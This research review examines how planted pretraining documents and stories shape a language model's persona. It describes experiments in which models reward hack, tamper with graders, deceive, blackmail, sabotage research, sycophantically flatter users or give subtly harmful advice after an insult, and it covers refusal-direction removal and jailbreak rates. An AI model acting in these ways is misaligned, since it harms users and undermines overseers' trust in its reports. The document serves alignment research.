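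So the planted documents offered some protection in this setting, but not enough to prevent a large shift. Unlike in Dispatch, the other 98% of the examples supported the planted values instead of being neutral, so good examples outnumbered bad ones by 49 to 1. Under strict Bayesian updating between a good and a bad character, the bad examples should have made almost no difference. The models moved more than this kind of updating predicts, whereas in Dispatch they moved less. A persona account that uses Bayes' rule loosely can accommodate both results, but it couldn't have predicted their size.

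### Rules that the fine-tuning never showed

The experiments so far test which of two motives a model adopts. Another way to test selection is to demonstrate some of a character's traits and check whether the model also shows the rest, as with cue traits and marker traits. Seven clauses of the charter can determine which crew is chosen. Baines and colleagues used five in the demonstrations and left out the other two, the weekly limit on runs and the rule about how often a crew had been passed over. In this experiment, every demonstration was a conflict case in which the Assistant followed the charter.

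Both the charter model and the control learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, so only the other two clauses test the effect of the documents. On cases that depended on those two clauses, the charter documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B.

The gain in the larger model is substantial, and fine-tuning alone can't explain it. Still, thousands of examples had supported the charter-following clerk, so the model should have been practically certain to select that character. It should then have followed all seven clauses about equally well, but it did not. One explanation is that a clerk with only five rules fits the demonstrations just as well and is simpler to imitate. The documents favoured the clerk with seven rules, but evidently not strongly enough to outweigh that simplicity.

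Part of the gain also depended on worked examples in the documents. About half of the charter documents followed an assignment from start to finish, so the models had already seen clerks apply the two missing clauses. When the researchers replaced the worked examples of those clauses with the same amount of text that only described them, the gain shrank in both models.

Another experiment on Gemma 3 12B returned to ambiguous demonstrations and removed the worked examples of every clause from the documents. In conflict cases, the model chose the charter's crew 65% of the time with the usual documents, 37% with descriptions only, and 22% in the control. Removing the examples therefore eliminated about two thirds of the gain over the control. For the profit documents, removing them made almost no difference, perhaps because "choose the lowest total" needs less practice than a sequence of tests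 and tie-breakers.

For a second invented setting, the researchers wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional version of the programming language with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. They then fine-tuned models on solutions that used four of the rules and avoided another four. If these examples had selected a Python 4 programmer, the models should have used the avoided rules more often, but they used them less. The average rate of use fell from 75% before fine-tuning to 50% after 1,024 examples in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 48% to 9% in Gemma 4 12B. Control models almost never used these rules, so the models had learned them from the documents.

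The design of the examples may be partly responsible. The researchers trained only on solutions that contained none of the missing rules. A programmer fluent in Python 4 would have used some of these rules now and then, so their absence from hundreds of programs is mild evidence of a programmer who doesn't use them. Similarly, if the selection stage of a planted-character experiment includes occasions when the character would normally show its marker, and the Assistant never does, the examples are evidence that the Assistant is not that character.

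An earlier experiment had a better result. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden motive for other researchers to try to discover. Their documents described 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a chat model's replies during training. One was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of the biases and held back the rest for testing. The model also exploited biases that this training had never rewarded.

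These held-out biases are good marker traits because a habit in one kind of text is mostly unrelated to a habit in another, unless the model has learned that reward models supposedly give both high scores. They are also easy to act on once the model recalls them. Adding chocolate to a recipe takes one step, while the model has to apply a held-out clause of the charter at the right point in a calculation. This difference may explain much of the gap between this result and the 53% in Dispatch. But the result doesn't require a persona explanation in any strong sense, because a model that has learned to seek high scores, and has learned from the documents what earns them, would behave the same way.

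### Rewarding answers instead of showing them

Baines and colleagues tested whether the planted motive would survive a switch from demonstrations to reinforcement learning. They took versions of Gemma 4 26B onto which they had grafted the effect of the documents, and rewarded them for correct assignments in the ambiguous Dispatch cases.

With ordinary fine-tuning on the ambiguous demonstrations, this charter model chose the charter's crew 40% of the time, compared with 20% for its control. With reinforcement learning and no reasoning before the answer, the difference shrank to about 8 percentage points, and both models preferred the cheapest crew.

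Both motives earned the reward, so it was as neutral as the demonstrations. In Bayesian terms, the documents should have mattered just as much. However, reinforcement learning builds on the answers a model already tends to give, and even the charter model slightly favoured the cheapest crew before the training, by 32% to 26%. Adding up quotes may also have been an easier way to earn the reward than applying the charter. Either would let the training favour profit even though no individual example does.

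Models that reasoned before answering did somewhat better. The charter documents moderately increased charter-following before any reinforcement learning, and 256 steps of training reduced it only slightly. In its reasoning, the model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases that appeared only in the documents, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

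### A model that still endorses the charter

The 164 profit examples changed the charter model's behaviour but had little effect on its statements. Baines and colleagues compared two versions of GLM-4.5-Air, both trained on charter documents. One was then fine-tuned only on ambiguous demonstrations and followed the charter 90% of the time. The other, whose fine-tuning included the 2% of examples that favoured profit, followed it 13% of the time.

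The two behaved almost identically in conversation. They did equally well on a quiz about the seven clauses and recited the rules equally often when asked how they would choose a crew. Both occasionally applied the fictional rules to real situations, such as choosing between two equally qualified nurses. They were about equally likely to put rules before profit in everyday dilemmas, for instance when a fairness policy favoured one supplier but another was cheaper.

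If the examples had replaced one character with another throughout the model, its stated preferences should have changed too. The examples seem instead to have changed how the model handles one kind of request. This doesn't contradict the persona selection model as stated, which doesn't include the claim that the Assistant is one coherent character in every context. But it shows that a model's opinions in conversation are poor evidence of which character it will act as in a task. An experimenter who had tested only the conversations would have missed the change.

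*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) suggests one reason training might stay confined in this way. Its experiments fine-tuned models under prompts that assigned them a role, such as a playful mentor or a competitor, and measured how much of the resulting behaviour stayed within that role. Some runs first used 8,000 pieces of ordinary web text to train the model to respond under the role prompt as it would without it. Behaviours trained afterwards spread more widely in all nine conditions. For reward hacking under the competitor prompt, the measure of confinement fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

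The Dispatch task may work like one of these roles. Its demonstrations have an unusual format and a one-line answer, so the model may treat them as a separate context from ordinary chat. Researchers could test this by first training the model to respond to Dispatch prompts in its normal conversational style. If the profit examples then changed its opinions as well as its assignments, the separation between the two contexts would explain the original result.

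### Changing what the examples imply

In the Dispatch experiments, documents change how likely each character is before fine-tuning. Documents or prompts can also change what an example implies about the character who would produce it. A harmful reply is normally evidence against a well-meaning assistant, because such an assistant would rarely give one. If the documents or prompt supply an innocent reason for the reply, a well-meaning assistant becomes almost as likely to give it as a malicious one. The example is then close to an ambiguous demonstration and should do little to select a malicious character.

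This may be why reward hacking largely doesn't spread into wider misalignment when the training prompt presents it as acceptable. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found this effect even though the models still learned to hack.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to get a similar effect from documents. They invented a special mode, named with a new token that had no associations from pretraining. In the documents, AI systems in this mode give dangerous advice, deceive people or help malicious users, while commentary explains that they do so for safety research and behave well otherwise. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of these documents, then gave it ordinary chat training. Finally, they fine-tuned it on harmful advice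 about money, medicine and extreme sports, with a prompt saying it was in the special mode.

Without the special token, the model gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but not the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The model trained on the documents still learned from the fine-tuning data. When the harmful advice in that data was in German, for instance, the model still tended to answer in German outside the special mode.

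This is a better outcome than Jose and Stastny got with documents that presented reward hacking as useful. They suggest that documents create new associations more easily than they break old ones. That fits both results, since O'Brien and colleagues gave the model a new token to attach the behaviour to. The behaviours and training methods also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A control experiment complicates the explanation. Some models trained on documents in which the special mode had nothing to do with harm, such as a set in which an AI in this mode related every question to baking. After fine-tuning on harmful advice, these harmless documents still reduced misalignment on the broader tests by about 13 percentage points, compared with about 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour. Much of the benefit may therefore come from teaching the model that behaviour in the special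 mode stays in that mode, whatever the behaviour implies about the model's character. The gap was much larger on harmful advice itself, where the documents about unsafe behaviour reduced misalignment by about 31 points and the harmless ones by 9. In reinforcement learning, the harmless documents failed to contain the misalignment, so the content of the documents mattered more there.

The separation between the two contexts was also weak. A prompt that said "quarantine mode" in ordinary words, without the special token, raised the rate of harmful advice from 21% to 51%. The method worked poorly in a smaller model from the same family. In the 120-billion-parameter model, 1.8 billion tokens of documents gave worse results than 300 million.

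O'Brien and colleagues also tried prompts alone, telling the model during fine-tuning that it was an assistant that deliberately gives harmful advice. The prompts reduced harmful advice in later tests more than the documents did, and worked about as well on the broader tests. Prompts are therefore simpler for developers, but documents have an advantage for testing persona accounts. Experimenters can use them to give a new token almost any meaning before the harmful examples appear, then compare what the same examples do under each meaning.

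## Whether a planted character survives ordinary post-training

Researchers designed the selection stages described so far with the planted character in mind, but the post-training of a commercial chat model has broader aims, such as teaching it to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. A planted character may not survive it. In the Dispatch experiments, contrary examples making up 2% of the fine-tuning undid most of a planted motive, and general chat training contains many thousands of examples of a helpful, well-behaved assistant. If persona accounts are right, these examples should greatly weaken a character that misbehaves, but have much less effect on a trait that ordinary conversations rarely bring up.

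### Documents about Claude's reward hacking

Hu and colleagues tested this in 2025 with two sets of documents about Claude and reward hacking. In one set, Claude wants above all to do what the user intends and never reward hacks, and Anthropic's training tasks have no flaws to exploit. In the other, Claude wants above all to maximise its reward, the tasks are full of flaws, and Claude always exploits them. The second set was larger (149.9 million tokens against 92.3 million) because it included three extra claims linking the pursuit of reward to reward hacking. Words about AI and reward hacking were about equally common in both sets, so any difference between the trained models should come from what the documents claim about Claude.

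The researchers trained a series of base models of different sizes on each set, along with a base model of Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They then gave the models tasks that invited cutting corners. One asked for a highly persuasive phone review, which a model could write by playing down the phone's reported faults. These are the rates of reward hacking before any post-training:

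| Model | No documents | Claude never reward hacks | Claude always reward hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in the series | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |

Reward hacking had shifted by the first check, after 16 training steps (about 15 million tokens), and most of the change came within 64 steps (about 59 million tokens), so the second set's extra length probably doesn't explain its larger effect. Two models in the series were exceptions. The smallest didn't reward hack less after the favourable documents, perhaps because it had trouble staying on task, and one of the larger ones didn't reward hack more after the unfavourable documents, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

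The documents also changed the models' stated reasons. The largest model reasoned about maximising its reward in 0.5% of its answers before the training and in 7.3% after training on the documents in which Claude always reward hacks. The favourable documents also raised the figure, to 2.2%, even though they made reward hacking rarer. Some of them presented following the user's intent as the best way to earn reward, and the model seems to have learned that reasoning along with the good behaviour.

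Hu and colleagues then applied several kinds of post-training to the Haiku models, each separately. The mildest was reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct answer format, which provides almost no evidence about the Assistant's character. Supervised training on conversations and reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless replies were closer to what a developer would use.

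| Post-training | Deception and tampering with tests | Reward hacking | Flattering users' political views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for format | Higher after the unfavourable documents | Moved in the direction of the documents | Moved in the direction of the documents |
| Supervised training on conversations | No increase | Slightly higher after the unfavourable documents | No significant effect with the production data |
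| Reinforcement learning for good replies | No increase in tampering; slightly more deception in one version | Small effects in both directions | Some effect remained |

The worst behaviours disappeared most completely, which fits the idea that chat training selects against a badly behaved character. But attempts to overwrite the function that graded the model's code were so rare that their disappearance is weak evidence. Even after the format training, the model trained on the unfavourable documents made such attempts in only 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model trained on no documents. The subtler behaviours are harder to interpret because a well-meaning assistant may also flatter people sometimes, so chat examples give less evidence against a character who does.

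More of the effect survived reinforcement learning than supervised training. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because supervised training uses replies from outside the model, while reinforcement learning uses replies the model produces itself. Developers normally use both in sequence, which would probably remove more of the effect than either did alone.

Some of the influence may also remain without showing in behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers first trained models to be helpful, and the models then rarely reasoned about reward. Next, they used reinforcement learning on tasks whose grader accepted both reward hacks and honest solutions. All the models learned to reward hack more, but those trained on the unfavourable documents reasoned about reward far more often than the rest. A test run right after chat training would not have shown this difference.

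The experiment has some practical weaknesses. It used tens of millions of tokens on one subject, all at the end of pretraining, which made the claims much more prominent than similar claims would be in natural data. Training on the documents also made the models somewhat less capable, since they wrote correct Python functions less often and ended reinforcement learning with lower rewards.

### How documents portray AI in general

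Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied how the training data portrayed AI systems in general, whereas Hu and colleagues' documents named Claude. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For two of the main models, synthetic documents made up about 1% of the data. One model's documents showed AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving badly. Both sets of documents explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. A third model was trained only on the natural data, and a fourth on natural data with most discussion of AI removed.

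The test had 4,174 questions, each asking an AI to choose between a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources. The synthetic documents were based on those, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

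All the models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. Tice and colleagues also trained versions in which the synthetic documents appeared only in midtraining, or only in an extra stage after it. The table gives the percentage of bad choices on the questions from articles. In the tests after post-training, a system prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

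| Documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural data only | 45 | 34 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 28 |
| Good AIs, throughout | 9 | 9 |
| Good AIs, midtraining only | 6 | 14 |
| Good AIs, extra final stage | 1 | 9 |
| Bad AIs, throughout | 51 | 21 |
| Bad AIs, midtraining only | 67 | 42 |
| Bad AIs, extra final stage | 74 | 43 |

The documents about good AIs clearly had a lasting effect, even when they came late and in a tenth of the quantity. When documents about bad AIs came late, the model still made more bad choices than the baseline after post-training, but when they ran through the whole of pretraining, it made fewer. This reversal would not be expected if documents simply set a prior that post-training then updates. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with long exposure to bad behaviour represents it more clearly, which makes it easier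 to target in post-training. However, they trained only one model per condition, and in the model with long exposure, the rate of bad choices had already fallen unexpectedly during midtraining, despite a steady supply of documents about bad AIs.

It's also uncertain how much of a character these models acquired. On the textbook questions, the documents about good AIs cut bad choices from 40% to 6% before post-training, so the effect went beyond memorised scenarios. But these questions had the same format and covered similar risks. The models hardly differed on a test of five broad personality traits, and Tice and colleagues conclude that the documents' effect may have been fairly narrow. The documents also didn't protect the models from emergent misalignment in a separate experiment.

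Long stories worked much less well than documents that focused closely on the AI's decision. In one set of stories, the researchers gave characters from classic fiction a kind and steadfast AI companion. Many of the tokens in these stories went to plot and scenery, and the situations were less like the test questions, so the result doesn't show that fiction is a poor way to plant a character. Another set described a virtuous being identified only by a special token. When the prompt told the model that it was this being, it made fewer bad choices than the baseline. But most discussion of AI had also been removed from this model's other training data, which lowers the rate by itself, so the result isn't good evidence that the character became attached to the new name.

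The practical benefit also depends on the quality of the post-training. OLMo-2 7B, a public model that wasn't trained on this set of documents, made bad choices only 8% of the time under the same system prompt. Tice and colleagues note that their own safety examples dealt mainly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than with AIs that deceive their developers or seek power. Without the flattering system prompt, post-training raised the rate of bad choices from 9% to 13% in the model trained throughout on documents about good AIs.

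### Could good examples backfire?

In the post *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a critic argues that a sufficiently capable model may recognise such documents as fabricated because nothing else in its training data would refer to the events they describe. The model might then find that a different character fits its situation better, such as a child whose parents taught it a false picture of the world because they didn't trust it, and who rebels on learning the truth. In persona terms, the existence of the documents would itself be evidence about what kind of assistant the model is.

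A defender of the method, whom the critic treats as one of its developers, replied that nobody has observed this. The defender thought a model that started with good values would be less likely to resent its earlier training than a model that started without them would be to resent its later training. The defender added that developers could tell the model that the stories are synthetic and why they exist, and cited Slocum and colleagues' finding that how reliable a source seems makes little difference to whether a model believes a planted claim.

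The critic supported labelling the stories but did not accept that the finding settles the matter. Alignment pretraining uses billions of tokens, far more than Slocum and colleagues used. The critic also expects larger models, which have a more detailed picture of the world, to represent more kinds of planted document differently from real knowledge. Slocum and colleagues' model did this with claims that contradict basic facts.

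Another commenter questioned the timing, because to react in this way a model would have to understand its situation while still in pretraining or remember the documents in detail much later. By then it would also have been trained on synthetic text written for many other purposes, and the commenter saw no reason for it to single out the stories about AI. The critic replied that these documents make claims about the world, unlike synthetic mathematics problems.

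The objection is still speculative, and the critic concedes that the evidence for it is weak. Researchers could test it by training two models on the same documents, telling only one of them that the documents are synthetic and what they are for, and comparing how much each trusts its developers after post-training. If the objection is right, the difference should be larger in more capable models.

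### A stronger model with reasoning training

Tice and colleagues' models were small, and their post-training didn't include the reinforcement learning that developers now use to teach reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment with a stronger model and that kind of training. Korbak and colleagues took a model about the size of o4-mini after its normal pretraining and trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good AIs (around 340 million tokens), a second on the same quantity about bad AIs, and a third on neither. All three then learned mathematics, coding and question answering through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

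The three models came out in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, though with smaller differences. The order did not hold on tests less closely related to the documents. The model trained on good AIs and the model trained on bad AIs scored similarly on all but two of a varied set of conversational tests, which covered things like deception in realistic chats and willingness to blackmail someone. Each model did better on one of the two exceptions. All three models had about the same average scores on tests where they worked as agents, for example on coding problems that they could pass only by cheating.

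On the conversational tests, models trained on documents about either good or bad AIs behaved at least as well as the model trained on neither. The two kinds of document helped about equally, so a good character is unlikely to be the reason. OpenAI suggests that both made alignment more prominent, which may have helped the model learn good behaviour from later training. On most of the conversational tests, the amount of reinforcement learning made more difference than the choice of documents.

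This is a fairly strong negative result for these documents, but weaker evidence about planting in general. The documents came only at the end of pretraining, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. The reinforcement learning also had little to do with an assistant's values, so it may never have selected either character. Hu and colleagues at least trained their model to give good replies, and so to behave like a particular sort of assistant.

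### Claude's constitution in documents and stories

Anthropic has had more success with documents that describe a character in greater depth. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about AIs that live up to it. After a short round of general chat training, the model resorted to blackmail in 19% of tests designed to elicit it, compared with 65% without this training on documents and stories. Neither the documents nor the stories were about blackmail. Even 14 million tokens of stories alone noticeably reduced misbehaviour.

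Some of the stories showed an AI handling self-criticism or a difficult conversation in a psychologically healthy way, and narrated its thoughts and feelings. Adding about 12,000 of these to the other documents reduced bad behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure that the psychology matters, since any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

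The benefit of the constitution documents also lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour. This contrasts with OpenAI's result, but the two experiments used different documents, models and reinforcement learning, so it is hard to say which difference was responsible. The model trained on the stories was compared with one that had no document training, not one trained on stories about badly behaved AIs, so the comparison can't rule out OpenAI's suggestion that the subject mattered more than the character.

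Two other observations bear more directly on whether the planted character and the Assistant are the same. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged other people's research more often when a test gave it a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished commercial model. Kutasov and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the model has not fully attached to the Claude persona. Like Qwen3-32B, which adopted a planted mistake more readily when the prompt named it, these models seem to have learned some things about a name without fully applying them to the default Assistant.

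### A persona present from the start of pretraining

Minder and colleagues tried to make this attachment easier with Synthetic Persona Pretraining, their August 2026 method of adding first-person reflections to pretraining documents. Each reflection follows the same special marker that later introduces the Assistant's replies, so post-training only has to connect the Assistant to a voice the model has already learned.

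The researchers began with a constitution of 35 numbered articles covering honesty, privacy, harm and similar subjects. They used a classifier to pick out potentially harmful documents in the pretraining data and added an equal quantity of harmless ones, for a total of 51.4 million documents. At a random point in each, another language model inserted a short reflection on the text so far, citing relevant articles by number. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training data. The researchers also prevented the persona's reflections from affecting how the documents continued.

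Besides the models with early or late reflections, the main experiment included one with both and two controls with neither. One control also learned nothing from the harmful documents. The early and late conditions differ in more than timing, because the final stage took more training steps than the one it replaced and concentrated on producing the reflections.

All five then went through the same fine-tuning on 300,000 single-turn conversations, 10% of them about safety. This stage differed from ordinary post-training because the model that had written the reflections also wrote the Assistant's replies, with the constitution in its prompt, and the replies cited articles as the reflections did. Even the controls therefore learned something about the intended persona from the chat data, so the experiment measures what the reflections added to that.

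The model with early reflections chose the action that fits the constitution in 66.7% of multiple-choice questions, against 55.2% for the standard control. It also chose the risky action 18.2 percentage points less often in a set of moral dilemmas that neither the reflections nor the chat data targeted. Late reflections had little effect on either measure. Worryingly, the standard control behaved best on dilemmas about resisting human attempts to change or correct the AI.

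The changes in the models' broader value rankings are uncertain. The two models with early reflections ranked 75% and 65% of value pairs in the order the constitution implies, compared with 28% to 32% for the others. But the rankings cover only 16 values, and none of these figures differs significantly from the 50% expected by chance.

Most of the advantage appeared only after chat training. At the end of pretraining, the model with early reflections scored 52.1% on the constitution questions and the control scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap on the dilemmas was 2.8 points. Pretraining seems to have given the model a persona that had little influence until post-training brought it out, much as the persona selection model would predict. The test format may be a simpler explanation. The researchers presented the earlier tests as plain text, but the persona had always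 spoken after its special marker, so some of the difference might have appeared earlier if the tests had used the marker.

### Two tests of persona binding

Minder and colleagues looked for persona binding in two ways. In the first, they replaced the persona's chat replies with ordinary replies to the same prompts. If the matching replies bind the Assistant to a persona from pretraining, they should help a model that has that persona more than one that doesn't. For a measure of bad behaviour such as the rate of risky choices, with R standing for that rate, the extra gain from binding is:

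(R with ordinary chat − R with matching chat), early reflections, minus the same difference for the control

The subtraction removes the effect that training on the matching replies would have on any model. A clear extra gain remained on the dilemmas. With ordinary chat data, the values planted in pretraining did not show up in the model's choices. The model with only late reflections behaved like the control here, and the model with both early and late reflections behaved like the model with only early reflections. Using the special marker in the chat format mattered much less than the content of the replies.

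The extra gain was much smaller on the other two measures, following the constitution and resisting jailbreaks. The matching replies still helped, but they helped the control by a similar amount. Replacing them with ordinary replies raised the jailbreak success rate from 12% to 39% in the model with both early and late reflections, but much of that increase could have occurred without the planted persona.

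This finding limits what developers can achieve by planting a persona, because a persona in the pretraining data doesn't automatically become the Assistant. Post-training that presents an assistant with a different manner may leave the planted persona unused. The finding may also help explain OpenAI's negative result, since nothing in that model's reasoning training resembled the AIs in the documents.

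The second test is closer to the cue-and-marker design. The researchers chose five articles of the constitution and, for each, removed every chat example that cited it. They fine-tuned the models on the remaining examples, then gave them questions that would normally call for the removed article. The cue was the habit of citing other articles, and the marker was the removed article's number. Averaged over the five articles, the model with early reflections cited the removed article at 21% of its usual rate, while the control never cited it.

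An article number is a good marker because there's no natural way to guess it, so the citations must have come from pretraining. The zero for the control is less informative than it looks, because that model had never seen the missing article and couldn't have cited it whatever character it had adopted. The test model also didn't cite one of the five articles, probably because the reflections had rarely cited it.

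The planted persona also doesn't fully explain the 21%. If the Assistant had fully become that persona, it should have cited the missing articles almost as often as before. The explanation suggested for the Python 4 results, that the demonstrations conspicuously lacked some rules, works less well here because the researchers removed the whole example whenever one cited a missing article. Perhaps the chat training both connected the model to the persona and taught it to cite a particular set of articles.

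Another, more basic difference from Pangolin is that the model practised writing the persona's reflections in millions of documents, rather than being told about a persona that cites articles. It later wrote chat replies after the same marker. A learned habit of citing articles after that marker could survive chat training even if the model doesn't represent a persona with consistent values. The dilemmas are better evidence of something broader than this habit, since they tested choices that the reflections didn't specifically address.

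Experiments with smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter models provide some evidence that the persona's voice matters. Replacing the first-person reflections with third-person comments or summaries of the document lowered scores on the constitution questions nearly to the control's. But even the best version scored only 37%, where guessing would give 25%, so the effect was small to begin with.

### Scale, refusals and further training

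The larger models benefited more on some tests. Early reflections reduced risky choices relative to the control by about 2 percentage points in models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and by about 18 points in models with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. The advantage on the hardest constitution questions grew from about 6 points to 18. The gains on the full set of constitution questions and on jailbreaks stayed roughly the same.

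This affects how to interpret negative results, because an experiment with only the smaller model would have found almost nothing on the dilemmas. But two model sizes can't establish a trend, particularly when the amount of training data also changed. Minder and colleagues also trained each version only once. Commercial models are much larger still and go through far more post-training.

Minder and colleagues also tried to break the link between the Assistant and the persona. In one test, they found the direction in the models' internal activity that best separated harmful from harmless requests and removed it from the weights. This largely eliminated refusals and made jailbreaks work on every model. The models with reflections lost the most protection. But those with early reflections still followed the constitution better than the others and made fewer risky choices.

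Another test kept the weights fixed and replaced the chat format with a plain transcript labelled "User" and "Assistant". Again, the models' refusals largely failed while their values hardly changed. Refusing a request and choosing well in a dilemma evidently depend on different things, and anyone who treats both as expressions of one character has to explain why refusals can fail so easily while values hold. The result also suggests that the planted values don't depend on the exact marker once post-training has brought them out, although the new format still labelled the speaker as an assistant.

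Changing the share of safety conversations in the chat data, from none to 60%, had little effect on the advantage of early reflections. But after later training on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching, an unrelated subject, all five models followed the constitution less well and made more risky choices. The models with early reflections kept their advantage, but their resistance to jailbreaks was no more durable than that of the others. On a simple test, the success rate of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples prevented most of the damage in all five models.

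The chemistry result is more encouraging than Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment with compassion for animals, in which 5,000 unrelated examples erased the advantage of documents added after pretraining. Early planting may partly explain the difference, but the two studies also differ in how much text they planted and in whether that text described the character or was written in its voice. Minder and colleagues have not yet tested whether the persona survives reinforcement learning.

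## Which story characters the Assistant takes after

Most of the planted characters described so far were AI systems, so a model had an obvious reason to connect them with the Assistant. The characters in *Story Imprinting* are humans who advise one another on everyday problems. After fine-tuning on the stories, the Assistant still picked up some of their habits, an effect the researchers call story imprinting. It took after some characters much more than others, depending on how closely they resembled it.

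### Training on stories instead of the Assistant's conduct

The researchers had a language model write each story in two steps. The model first wrote a dialogue, usually between someone who needs help and someone who gives it. The researchers then prompted it to add third-person narration around the dialogue. Because the steps are separate, researchers can put different narration around the same dialogue. The stories had little plot and averaged between 500 and 1,000 words, depending on the experiment.

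In most of the experiments, each training example was a short request for a story, and the Assistant's reply was the whole story. The request never mentioned the habit under study. The Assistant was only a storyteller and never gave a user bad advice or brought up bees in its own voice, so the examples didn't demonstrate the behaviour the researchers later looked for. Their main tests were ordinary conversations with a user, several turns long, in situations the stories hadn't covered.

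### Helpers who turn harmful after an insult

The first experiment used stories in which a knowledgeable helper gives advice on something like planning a trip. In some stories, the person asking for help suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. In the others, nobody is rude and the advice stays good. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, of which 0, 100 or 2,000 included the insult and the harmful advice.

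The researchers tested the models with Bloom, a tool in which one language model plays the user and another grades the conversation. The 12 test situations included insulin doses, mortgages and faulty wiring, where bad advice can do more damage than in the stories. Each situation had a polite version and one in which the user insults the Assistant once. The researchers didn't tell the model playing the user what they were looking for, so its instructions didn't push it to coax bad advice out of the Assistant.

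When the training data included 100 sabotage stories (1.7% of the data), the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. After training on benign stories alone, the rate with a rude user was 0.9%. In one example, the Assistant gave careful advice about a circuit breaker that kept tripping, but after the user insulted the Assistant, it recommended bypassing the breaker.

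After an insult, the Assistant may give bad advice because it takes the insult as a rejection of what it said and backs down to please the user, which isn't sabotage. To reduce this problem, the researchers ran a second test with fixed messages, in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In one scenario, the user mentions using supplemental oxygen while reading in the evening, and later asks whether to read by a wax candle or a battery-powered one. After an insult, GPT-4.1 trained on 2,000 sabotage stories recommended the dangerous option between 8% and 64% of the time, depending on the scenario, while the model trained on 100 stories almost never did.

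The sabotage habit carries over to the Assistant, but the only evidence that 100 stories are enough for GPT-4.1 comes from the looser test. Kimi-K2.6, the other chat model in the study, recommended the dangerous option 3% to 22% of the time after training on 100 sabotage stories, but it also did so 13% of the time in one scenario after training on only benign stories.

### A dislike that nobody mentions

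The second experiment used stories in which the narration shows a helper's preference through body language, while the dialogue never expresses it. In the dialogue, the helper gives good advice about a spreadsheet or comforts someone going through a difficult time. In one story, the helper's fingers stop mid-keystroke when spreadsheets come up, although the explanation that follows is correct. Two language models screened the stories, and the researchers removed any whose narration named a preference outright.

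The experiment used three sets of 4,000 stories. The helpers in one set seem to like spreadsheets and dislike giving emotional support. The helpers in another seem to have the opposite preferences, and the third set has neutral narration. After fine-tuning, Kimi-K2.6 had to choose one task from each pair it was given. Some pairs contained a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task, like those in the stories. Others contained a logic task, such as a hard Sudoku, and a request to recommend comforting books or films. The stories didn't cover either of these kinds of task.

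| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic over comforting media |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral | 43% | 36% |
| Helpers like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helpers dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The stories clearly changed the choice between the two kinds of work. The liking for spreadsheets also carried over to logic tasks, while the dislike had little effect there. A version with Latin and botany gave similar results. Kimi-K2.6 chose Latin 81% of the time after stories about helpers who seemed to like it and 22% after those about helpers who seemed to dislike it. Even the neutral stories moved GPT-4.1 substantially away from spreadsheets, and the researchers didn't investigate why.

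No character states a preference, so the Assistant can't have copied one. But this experiment doesn't show that the model learned the preference from the character. In the first set, most of the pleasant narration surrounds spreadsheets, so the model may have learned to associate spreadsheets with pleasant things. Stories in which the helper enjoys the spreadsheet and the other person hates it would help separate the two explanations.

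### Two characters with the same trigger

To find out which characters influence the Assistant most, the researchers put two types in the same training data and gave each its own marker trait. The design, which they call a rival pair, works as follows:

1. Half of the 8,000 stories have a friendly, competent helper. The other half have a rival, such as a dismissive one who resents being asked and tries to end the conversation.
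2. Both types have the same trigger. In half of each type's stories, the other person forbids something, for instance by ruling out a particular dataset or material. In the rest, nobody does.
3. After the trigger, each type shows a different marker. The friendly helper works facts about bees into every reply, and the dismissive one does the same with crows.
4. The researchers fine-tune a model on all the stories. In the test, a simulated user chats with the Assistant for two turns and then forbids something, and a grader checks the replies for bees and crows.
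5. They repeat everything with the animals swapped and average the results.

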